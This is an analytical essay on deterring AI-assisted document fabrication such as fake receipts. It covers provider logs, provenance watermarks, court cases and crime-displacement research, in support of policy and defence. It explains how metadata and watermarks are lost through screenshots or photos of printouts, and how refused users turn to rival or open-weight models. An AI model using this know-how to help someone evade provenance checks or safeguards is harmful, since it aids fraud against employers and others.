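In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied theft by waiters and bartenders at 392 American restaurants in five chains. In the most common trick, a waiter took payment for a drink, used the computer to move it to the bill of another table that had ordered the same thing, and pocketed the difference. The tills already recorded these transfers. Between 2010 and 2012, the restaurants added software that searched the records for such patterns and sent managers a weekly report naming the staff responsible.

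The supplier installed the software on its own team's schedule, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with restaurants still waiting for it. The supplier also ran the software on older transactions, which showed how much staff had stolen before anyone was checking. After installation, identifiable theft fell by 22 per cent, or about $24 a week per restaurant, while revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7 per cent.

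To avoid false accusations, the software flagged only blatant cases, so total theft may have fallen by much more than $24. The large rise in revenue is evidence against the alternative, that some staff switched to tricks the software could not recognise. Pierce and colleagues think staff who could no longer steal also worked harder for tips.

Few managers seem to have fired the people named in the reports. New staff were expensive to train, and there were too many thieves to replace. Most managers announced the software or let staff find out about it, and almost all of the fall in theft came from existing staff changing their behaviour. The draft concluded that misconduct results mainly from management policies, but in the published version Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) say only that both policies and personal ethics can influence it. The later wording is easier to defend, since the study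 did not measure anyone's ethics.

The restaurants had kept the records for some time without stopping the thefts. Theft fell once someone was reading the records and the staff knew it.

A 2002 field experiment by Daniel Nagin and colleagues studied something closer to fabrication. As Pierce and colleagues describe it, some call-centre workers reported donations that nobody had promised. The employer checked by telephoning supposed donors, and the researchers varied how much checking the workers could expect. Many workers cheated less when they expected more checks, but a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour. Whether they did was related to how well they thought the employer treated them. Unlike a log, a call to the donor also shows whether the pledge was real.

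### Caller identification

In the late 1980s the New Jersey telephone company introduced two ways to trace nuisance calls. Caller-ID displayed the caller's number to any customer who bought a small screen and paid a monthly fee. Call Trace let a customer dial a code after a call, and the company then recorded the number for the authorities without showing it to the customer.

Clarke (1990), in *Deterring Obscene Phone Callers*, compared the summers of 1988 and 1989. In the 57 exchange areas that had the new services by 1989, cases handled by the company's nuisance call bureau fell by about 25 per cent. In the 155 areas without them, cases fell by about 4 per cent, so callers did not seem to have moved on to victims there. Clarke warned that these were cases, not calls. Some customers may have read the number off the screen and dealt with the caller themselves.

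In an earlier trial of Caller-ID in one county, the bureau placed a third fewer traps (the older device for tracing calls), although fewer than 1 per cent of customers had bought the service. If Caller-ID caused that fall by deterring callers, they must have greatly overestimated the risk of being identified. Clarke feared that such an effect would fade as callers learned the true odds, as it did among drivers after Britain introduced the breathalyser. A provider that announces it keeps logs might likewise deter fabrication at first, then lose that effect if nobody ever hears of a consequence.

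A model provider has two tools that resemble the two services. A provenance mark is a visible or hidden signal in a file that records how the file was made or which tool made it. It works like Caller-ID because it reaches the person who receives the file. A log works like Call Trace because it stays with the provider until someone with authority asks for it.

### From a prompt to a consequence

A log of a dishonest request leads to a penalty only if the provider stores it, software flags it, a person reviews it, and someone who can punish the user finds out.

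Storage is the most reliable step. According to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, OpenAI keeps chats on a personal account until the user deletes them, then usually removes them from its servers within 30 days, as Anthropic does. OpenAI also deletes temporary chats within 30 days, but it may keep data for longer if it has banned the account or the law requires it. Thirty days is short compared with the typical fraud in the ACFE's latest report, which went on for a year before anyone detected it.

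Flagging and review target dangers other than fabrication. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, report that OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of dangerous behaviour and passes some to human reviewers. The reviewers tell the police if they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A false dinner receipt falls far below that threshold. A provider can ban the account, but it usually doesn't know where the user works.

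The table uses invented percentages to show how the steps combine. It compares a provider's log of a personal account with an employer's log of an account it pays for.

| Step | Provider's log | Employer's log |
|---|---|---|
| The log still exists | 90% | 90% |
| Software flags the request | 20% | 20% |
| A person reviews the flag | 10% | 50% |
| Someone who can punish the employee finds out | 5% | 90% |
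| All four happen | 0.09% | 8.1% |

In the earlier example of a $50 claim, 5.8 per cent of staff cheat when a fake takes $1 of effort and the employer catches one in twenty. Adding the provider's log would reduce that to 5.7 per cent. If the employer's log worked independently of the existing checks, the total chance of detection would rise to 12.7 per cent, and the expected penalty of about $51 would make the claim unprofitable even for someone with no scruples. These results assume that employees know their chance of being caught. The employer's log would miss anyone who made the receipt on a personal phone.

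### The frauds that providers report

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish reports on how people misuse their models, and organised groups carry out most of the frauds they highlight. The fraud section of a report by Anthropic (2025) has four case studies: the profiling of victims from stolen data, a shop for stolen card details, a chatbot for romance scams, and a service that creates false identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people using ChatGPT to prepare materials for deceptive IT job applications. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

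The 2026 reports describe similar cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) adds that other accounts posed as law firms and US officials. According to Bitdefender's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks*, OpenAI found signs of human trafficking and forced criminality in some scam compounds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and treats scams and fraud as one of seven areas of harm, which also include influence operations.

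The reports are therefore little help in estimating how often office workers fabricate documents. AppZen caught 745 employees with AI-made receipts by examining the receipts themselves. A provider's investigators can recognise a scam network because many accounts send similar requests over several weeks, but an employee who asks for one fake restaurant bill leaves no such pattern. Even with organised groups, one provider may see only part of the work, because the groups may use different models at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes.

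Stricter scanning would catch more ordinary fraud, but would also flag many honest people. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. Someone asking whether a message is a scam may type much the same words as a scammer who wants it polished. At that ratio, a filter that could not tell them apart would be wrong about three of every four users it flagged.

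A provider faces the same problem with requests for receipts. An employer that has both the log and the expense claims can compare them, but even a match doesn't prove that the employee invented the purchase, because they may have been replacing a lost receipt.

### Accounts run by the employer

Many of the people who told Emburse they had faked receipts used tools their employer paid for, and employers manage such accounts much as they manage company email, according to The Washington Post. Anthropic, for instance, gives some administrators tools to see chats and files. A line manager who learns of a suspicious request can also speak privately to the employee before they do it again. Most of the restaurant managers did something similar when they told staff about the software instead of firing anyone.

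OpenAI and Anthropic also offer some business customers zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their conversations. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this because they handle confidential information. But if the customer doesn't keep its own log either, nobody can later reconstruct who asked for what.

An employer has every reason to keep logs and read them when an employee is cheating it, but a company that is deceiving the public controls the evidence of its own deception. A company that plans to publish invented test results can choose an account that leaves no record with the provider, and keep none itself. A regulator could close this gap by requiring companies in certain industries to keep the logs for a fixed period, as many already must with financial records.

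### Chat logs in court

Courts have mostly seen chat logs after someone came under suspicion. Waldvogel and De Vynck found 12 court cases in two years that cited chat logs, although police and litigants do not have to present everything they obtain. The logs often came from the user's own phone or computer, sometimes because the user agreed to a search. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so this was roughly one user in ten million.

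The best-known ruling concerns Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million and falsifying corporate records. After learning that he was under investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. The FBI searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these conversations. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the documents.

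Rakoff (2026) disagreed in *United States v. Heppner*. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. The conversations were also not confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose them to regulators and other third parties. The separate protection for work that lawyers prepare for a case did not apply either.

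A jury convicted Heppner on all counts in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GWG Holdings Chair Found Guilty of Looting $150 Million* (2026). The chats did not expose the fraud, because he wrote them after the investigation had begun. Law360's *USA v. HEPPNER* notes that the judge thought using them at trial could cause problems.

Other judges have been more protective. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also decided in February 2026, a woman suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to help with her filings. The defendants demanded her prompts, the chatbot's answers and her activity logs. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* reports that the judge refused the demand, treating the material as preparation for a lawsuit. Dunn's *2 Discovery Rulings Break With Heppner On AI Privilege Issue* (2026) reports two rulings that depart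 from Rakoff's.

Rakoff's reliance on the privacy policy is the weakest part of his opinion. Lawfare points out that law firms can store privileged documents with cloud companies without waiving privilege if those companies take reasonable steps to keep them confidential. The most important case, in which a client uses a business account at a lawyer's direction, is unresolved, according to The National Law Review.

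This disagreement matters little for ordinary fabrication, such as an employee asking a chatbot for a false invoice, because the contested protections cover legal advice and preparation for a lawsuit.

Logs are particularly useful for distinguishing deception from carelessness because they can show what a person knew. In a Michigan case that Waldvogel and De Vynck describe, a salesman sued by his former employer asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The judge found compelling evidence that the salesman had intentionally withheld information and ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal costs. A lawyer who blames an invented citation on haste would struggle to defend that excuse if the log contained a chatbot warning that the case might not exist.

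Courts can also put parties at a disadvantage for not keeping a log. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling about an expert witness whose team used AI to choose which documents she reviewed. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so her side had to disclose them, but nobody had kept a complete record. Experts who expect such rulings have a reason to save their prompts, and a missing log may then look suspicious in itself.

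### Tracking dots

Many colour laser printers and copiers print a faint pattern of yellow dots on every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the pattern on one type of Xerox printer and found that it contained the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The dots identify only the machine, so an investigator still has to find out who used it. They were also of limited use against amateur counterfeiters, most of whom used ink-jet printers.

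The best-known case involving the dots shows why other records matter too. In 2017 Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor, sent a secret report to The Intercept, which published a scan with the dots visible. According to the FBI, however, investigators identified her through her employer's records. Six people had printed the report, and only Winner had been in email contact with The Intercept from her work computer.

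### Signed metadata and hidden watermarks

AI companies mark images in two main ways. The first is signed metadata, usually in a format called C2PA after the coalition of technology and media companies that developed it. The tool that makes or edits the file attaches a record of how it did so and a digital signature that no longer matches if someone alters the record or the picture. The second is a hidden watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which slightly changes the pixels in a pattern that only a detector can pick up.

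What reaches the finance department depends on how the employee sends the receipt.

| What the employee submits | Signed metadata | Hidden watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | Intact, unless a website strips it | Intact |
| A screenshot | Lost | Usually readable |
| A photograph of a printout | Lost | May be unreadable |
| An image from a tool that adds no marks | None | None |

Metadata is easy to lose by accident. Many expense apps ask employees to photograph a paper receipt, and the photograph doesn't carry the original file's metadata. A watermark is harder to remove, but deliberate editing can still damage it, and readers need the right detector to find it. Detection results can also be inconsistent. Google's tool, for example, gave two different results for the White House's altered arrest photograph.

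A missing mark does not show whether a receipt is genuine or fake, because genuine receipts do not have one either. Some cameras now sign the photographs they take, but the signature certifies only that the camera took the picture, which could be of a printed fake.

A provenance mark does not prove deception. An employee who uses an AI tool to sharpen a photo of a crumpled but genuine receipt may submit an image with the same mark as a fabricated receipt. An employer should therefore treat a mark as a reason to check the purchase.

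Provenance marks are much less useful for text and data. Retyping a false inspection report removes any metadata, and a column of invented measurements has little room for a watermark.

### Who looks for the marks

A mark has little effect if no one reads it, as was the case with the restaurant tills before the software arrived. Some expense systems read image metadata, but it is unclear how many can detect hidden watermarks. Scientific journals mostly check images for copying and manipulation, and do not seem to have a general rule requiring authors to supply signed originals.

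Two new laws require providers to mark AI-generated content, but neither obliges a finance department or a journal to look for the marks. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that machines can detect. It set a starting date of 2 August 2026, though during 2026 EU legislators negotiated extra time for systems already on the market. California's AI Transparency Act, which was postponed to the same date, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that detects them. It does not cover text.

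### Privacy and honest use

People made many of the same objections to Caller-ID. Critics warned that it could reveal where women in refuges were and discourage people from calling helplines or giving information anonymously. California banned the service unless callers could block it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Hope to Disconnect New Technology That Displays Caller’s Phone Number*. The New Jersey company replied that blocking would undermine deterrence. Both sides had a point, because blocking protects obscene callers as well as frightened ones.

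Logs expose far more than a telephone number, since a person may have told the same chatbot about an illness, a divorce and an expense claim. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI lets outside companies review conversations without users' consent. In another privacy case, OpenAI argued that it expressly tells users in its terms that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Those terms may protect OpenAI in court, but they do not deter users who have not read them from fabricating documents.

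A provenance mark is less intrusive, because it can show that a tool made one image without naming the user or revealing any other conversation. It also goes directly to the employer, who has the claim and can check it. For small workplace frauds, marks therefore seem a better first step than more scanning of private chats, provided employers look for them.

Employers' logs are risky when the employer is the one deceiving people. A technician who suspects that a safety report is false might ask the company's chatbot how to report it, and a manager with access to the log could read the question before the technician contacts a regulator. Staff who know this may say nothing, which would remove one of the main ways that institutional deception is exposed.

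## Where blocked users go, and who can make providers act

An employee can try another chatbot if one refuses, or choose a tool that keeps no logs if logs are a worry. If everyone did so, a provider's controls would change which tools people use without reducing the number of fakes. Early critics of situational crime prevention expected this kind of displacement, and criminologists have since tested for it many times.

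### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures, which together checked for displacement 574 times. They found signs of it in 26 per cent of the checks. In 27 per cent, crime also fell among places or targets that the measure did not cover, an effect called diffusion of benefits. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction. Later reviews of policing in crime hot spots and larger areas also found displacement uncommon.

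The percentages are shares of the checks made for displacement, not shares of crimes. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement, which is a loose standard. To detect displacement, most evaluations compared crime in the treated area with crime in a surrounding zone and in a control area, a method that would miss a burglar who switched to targets across town.

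Physical crime may also be a poor guide to software misuse. In interviews published in 1984, only 43 per cent of burglars said they would look for another target when something stopped them. But a burglar who gives up on one street has to travel to another and learn its risks, while someone refused by one chatbot can open a different one in a new tab.

The evidence is also weakest on changes of method, the kind of displacement that matters most here. Guerette and Bowers found 49 checks for it, most too poorly designed to be reliable. In one better study, Kate Bowers and colleagues examined houses where a scheme had blocked access from the rear. After a delay, burglars began entering from the front more often, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

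### Attack-for-hire websites

Research on "booters" comes closer to the case of AI tools. These websites charge a few dollars a month to flood someone else's internet connection with traffic until it fails. Many customers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game, and they need almost no technical skill.

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters, which sell DDoS attacks, that such attacks are illegal. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, compared attacks on British and American targets, since people mostly attack others in their own country. Attacks on British targets had been rising through 2017 but stayed flat during the campaign, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. The effect did not last long after the adverts stopped. *The effect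 of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, by Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), studied seven later campaigns in six European countries and found mixed results.

Police have also seized the websites themselves. The table gives the findings of Collier and colleagues on the 2018 operation, and of Vu, Kristoff and colleagues on the next two (*Assessing the Aftermath*, 2025).

| Operation | Effect on attacks | What happened to the market |
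|---|---|---|
| December 2018, 15 web addresses | Down by about a third for 10 weeks | The one large booter left took about 60% of the recovering market |
| December 2022, 49 web addresses | Down by 20–40% for at most six weeks | About half the booters returned, with 80–90% less traffic |
| May 2023, 13 web addresses | No clear effect | All 11 booters returned, typically within two days |

Attacks often dip around Christmas, so the figures for December 2022 may overstate what the police achieved. Even so, many customers did not follow their booter to its new address. Attacks recovered anyway, perhaps because new booters opened or the remaining customers attacked more often.

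Vu and colleagues also recorded visits to the seized domains, which displayed a police warning. Three-quarters of the visitors, identified by IP address, tried only one seized site. Those visitors may have gone on to a booter that was still open, as about half were after the first wave, but the researchers could not see visits to those sites.

A change in payment methods shows more clearly how much inconvenience people will tolerate. Collier and colleagues cite a study of a large booter that lost access to PayPal. Only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin. Some of the others may have found another booter, but the original one lost most of its PayPal customers, even though a determined customer could have learned to use Bitcoin in an afternoon.

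Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that turning booters from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals "would be a win". It would be a win for the teenagers, but the victims gain less if the criminals launch as many attacks as everyone did before. Likewise, an employer would gain little if fewer employees made the same number of fake receipts.

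### When a deepfake site closed

Evidence about fabricated images is less encouraging. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for such images, shut down. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked three other sites and used each site's other pornography sections to estimate what would have happened without these events.

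Activity rose on all three sites. On one, the deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more new or returning contributors. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro attribute this mainly to displacement, but former MrDeepfakes users can hardly account for all of it, since that site had 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 134 a week. The rise also began in March, before either event, so growing demand or better tools probably explain part of it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the closure failed to reduce total activity than that MrDeepfakes users moved to other sites.

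It is also a limited test of the law, because it ended in September 2025 and websites did not have to remove images on request until May 2026. These users were also already searching for forbidden material, which makes them more like habitual forgers than an employee who has lost a receipt.

### What a blocked forger can use instead

An employee who cannot get a fake receipt from one chatbot has at least four substitutes. The table shows invented times for someone with no technical skill, with the cost of that time calculated at $30 an hour. It applies these figures to the earlier example of a $50 claim with a 5 per cent chance of detection. Each row assumes that staff know about the tool, have no easier option, and get an equally convincing receipt.

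| Tool | Time per receipt | Effort | Staff who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original chatbot, before it refuses | 2 minutes | $1 | 5.8% |
| A rival provider's chatbot | 4 minutes | $2 | 5.6% |
| A receipt template website | 8 minutes | $4 | 5.2% |
| An image editor | 40 minutes | $20 | 2% |
| An open-weight model, installed for one receipt | About 2 hours | $61 | 0% |
| An open-weight model, installed for 20 receipts | 8 minutes | $4 | 5.2% |

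(An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without the provider's supervision.)

If one provider refuses and its rivals do not, the share of staff who cheat falls only from 5.8 to 5.6 per cent. Even if every chatbot refused, 5.2 per cent would still cheat, because they could use the template websites. But people do not always look for the next easiest tool. If three-quarters of those who would use a rival never tried one, only 1.4 per cent of staff would cheat. The share of people who look for another tool after a chatbot refuses them therefore matters more than the few extra minutes that tool takes, and no published study appears to have measured that share.

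Blocked users are most likely to switch if they already use two chatbots, have a colleague who knows a template site, or expect to make many fakes. Installing an open-weight model makes little sense for faking one lunch receipt, but some websites run such models for their visitors, who then don't need to install anything.

An organisation can switch to an open-weight model more easily than any of its employees could alone. A company that wants false inspection reports can pay an engineer to install the model once, perhaps without saying why. Its managers can then use the model to write the reports themselves, with no provider logging their requests. Refusals by the main providers would force such a company to find human accomplices again only if open-weight models were not good enough to write the reports.

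### How close the unguarded tools are

For images of ordinary documents, open-weight models seem close enough to hosted ones. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* compares the models available on 1 October 2026. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image 2.1 can edit selected parts of a picture and work from up to ten reference images, while the company's hosted Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro accepts at most three. Alibaba advertises the hosted model as strong at dense text in several languages, which matters for forged documents. These are the developers' own descriptions, not results from a common test.

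Identity documents remain harder to forge than restaurant receipts, which have little of the structure and fine detail that forensic examiners check. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, from January 2026, found that open-source and publicly available hosted models could imitate an identity document's general look but not these features.

Hosted models also differ widely in what they refuse, as the tests of Claude and Grok on academic fraud showed. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) found similar variation for images. In one category of requests involving protected material, Titan Image G2 refused 66 per cent, GPT Image 1 refused 37 per cent and Gen-4 Image refused 18 per cent. The spread suggests that a persistent user has a fair chance of finding a more permissive provider, although refusing to copy a cartoon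 character is a different task from refusing to forge an invoice.

### Why providers do too little

A provider loses customers when it refuses requests, while employers and other potential victims get most of the benefit. Competition makes this worse, because a provider that refuses alone loses some honest users to its rivals along with the dishonest ones, and prevents less fraud than it would if the rivals refused too.

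A shared standard would reduce both problems, since users would gain less by switching and no provider would lose customers for being strict. Software makers accepted a standard for banknotes, but no single body like a central bank issues receipts. Providers would instead have to agree on a test, such as a common set of honest and dishonest requests with published refusal rates, and template websites would have no reason to join.

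### What super controllers can do

Regulators, courts, large customers and insurers could each give providers a stronger reason to act.

The EU's AI Act currently does little about fabrication at work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against it. But the code is voluntary, and its safety measures concern systemic risks, which a fake dinner receipt is unlikely to pose. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. They cover safety components and listed uses such as the administration of justice, so a general image generator would not become high-risk just because someone used it to inflate an expense claim.

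California's marking law relies partly on contracts. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company to keep the hidden marks working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled them. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such licences have much force for open-weight models, because the downloadable files are probably not protected by copyright. They would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly. Government lawyers can also act where model makers do not. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued companies that had modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

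Making providers liable for fraud would shift some of the loss onto them, but liability suits large losses better than small ones. No employer will sue over a $32 lunch, and an employer that did would have to prove which tool made the receipt. A regulator could avoid this difficulty by testing models itself and fining providers that fail. Strict rules in one country might still send users to foreign providers. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that after two large American sex-advertising sites closed in 2018 because of new laws, advertising increased within months on foreign sites outside the reach of American courts.

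An employer that buys chatbot accounts for its staff can use the contract, without any new law, to require the provider to restrict the generation of realistic receipts and keep logs for a year. The employer is also the potential victim of fake receipts, so the provider has a commercial reason to listen. The contract cannot cover personal accounts, and a company that intends to deceive its regulator will not ask for such terms.

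An insurer that covers employers against staff fraud could offer lower premiums to employers that check expense claims against card payments. It could use premiums in a similar way with providers that buy liability cover, but providers would want that cover only if they faced enough liability. Payment companies have more direct power over template websites that charge for receipts, as PayPal had over the booters.

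### Checking the claim instead of the tool

Checking a dinner claim with the restaurant works whichever tool made the receipt. The next table compares better checking with provider friction, again for the $50 claim. Friction adds $4 of effort at one provider, but using a rival's chatbot takes $2 of effort in total. Better checking doubles the chance of detection from 5 to 10 per cent.

| Measure | Staff who cheat if nobody can switch | Staff who cheat if everyone can switch |
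|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Friction at one provider | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Better checking by the employer | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Both | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Switching removes most of the benefit of friction but none of the benefit of checking, so an employer with money for only one measure should spend it on checking.

But the check has to be on the purchase, not the picture. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested six detectors on pictures made with downloadable models. With each detector set to pass 95 per cent of genuine images, the best one caught 73 per cent of AI-made versions of ordinary photographs, but only 59 per cent of AI-made versions of documents such as receipts and tickets. Training on documents narrowed the gap but did not close it. Asking for more pictures does not help much either, because a forger can make several consistent images from the same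 references, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* points out. It recommends authenticated records from the source and confirmation through a separate channel.

Provider controls are still worth having, because many recipients never check. A small firm may approve every claim under $50, and a landlord may have no way to confirm a tenant's payslip. One change to a popular chatbot gives all these recipients some protection. Light measures, such as a "sample" overlay or a warning, are easiest to justify, since dishonest users can switch to another tool even when controls are heavy.

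Neither measure does much about an organisation that deceives the public, because it can run its own model and its customers cannot inspect its records. A regulator that suspects invented safety tests can ask the laboratory for its original measurements, but the company may have fabricated those as well. The regulator can also buy the product in a shop and test it.
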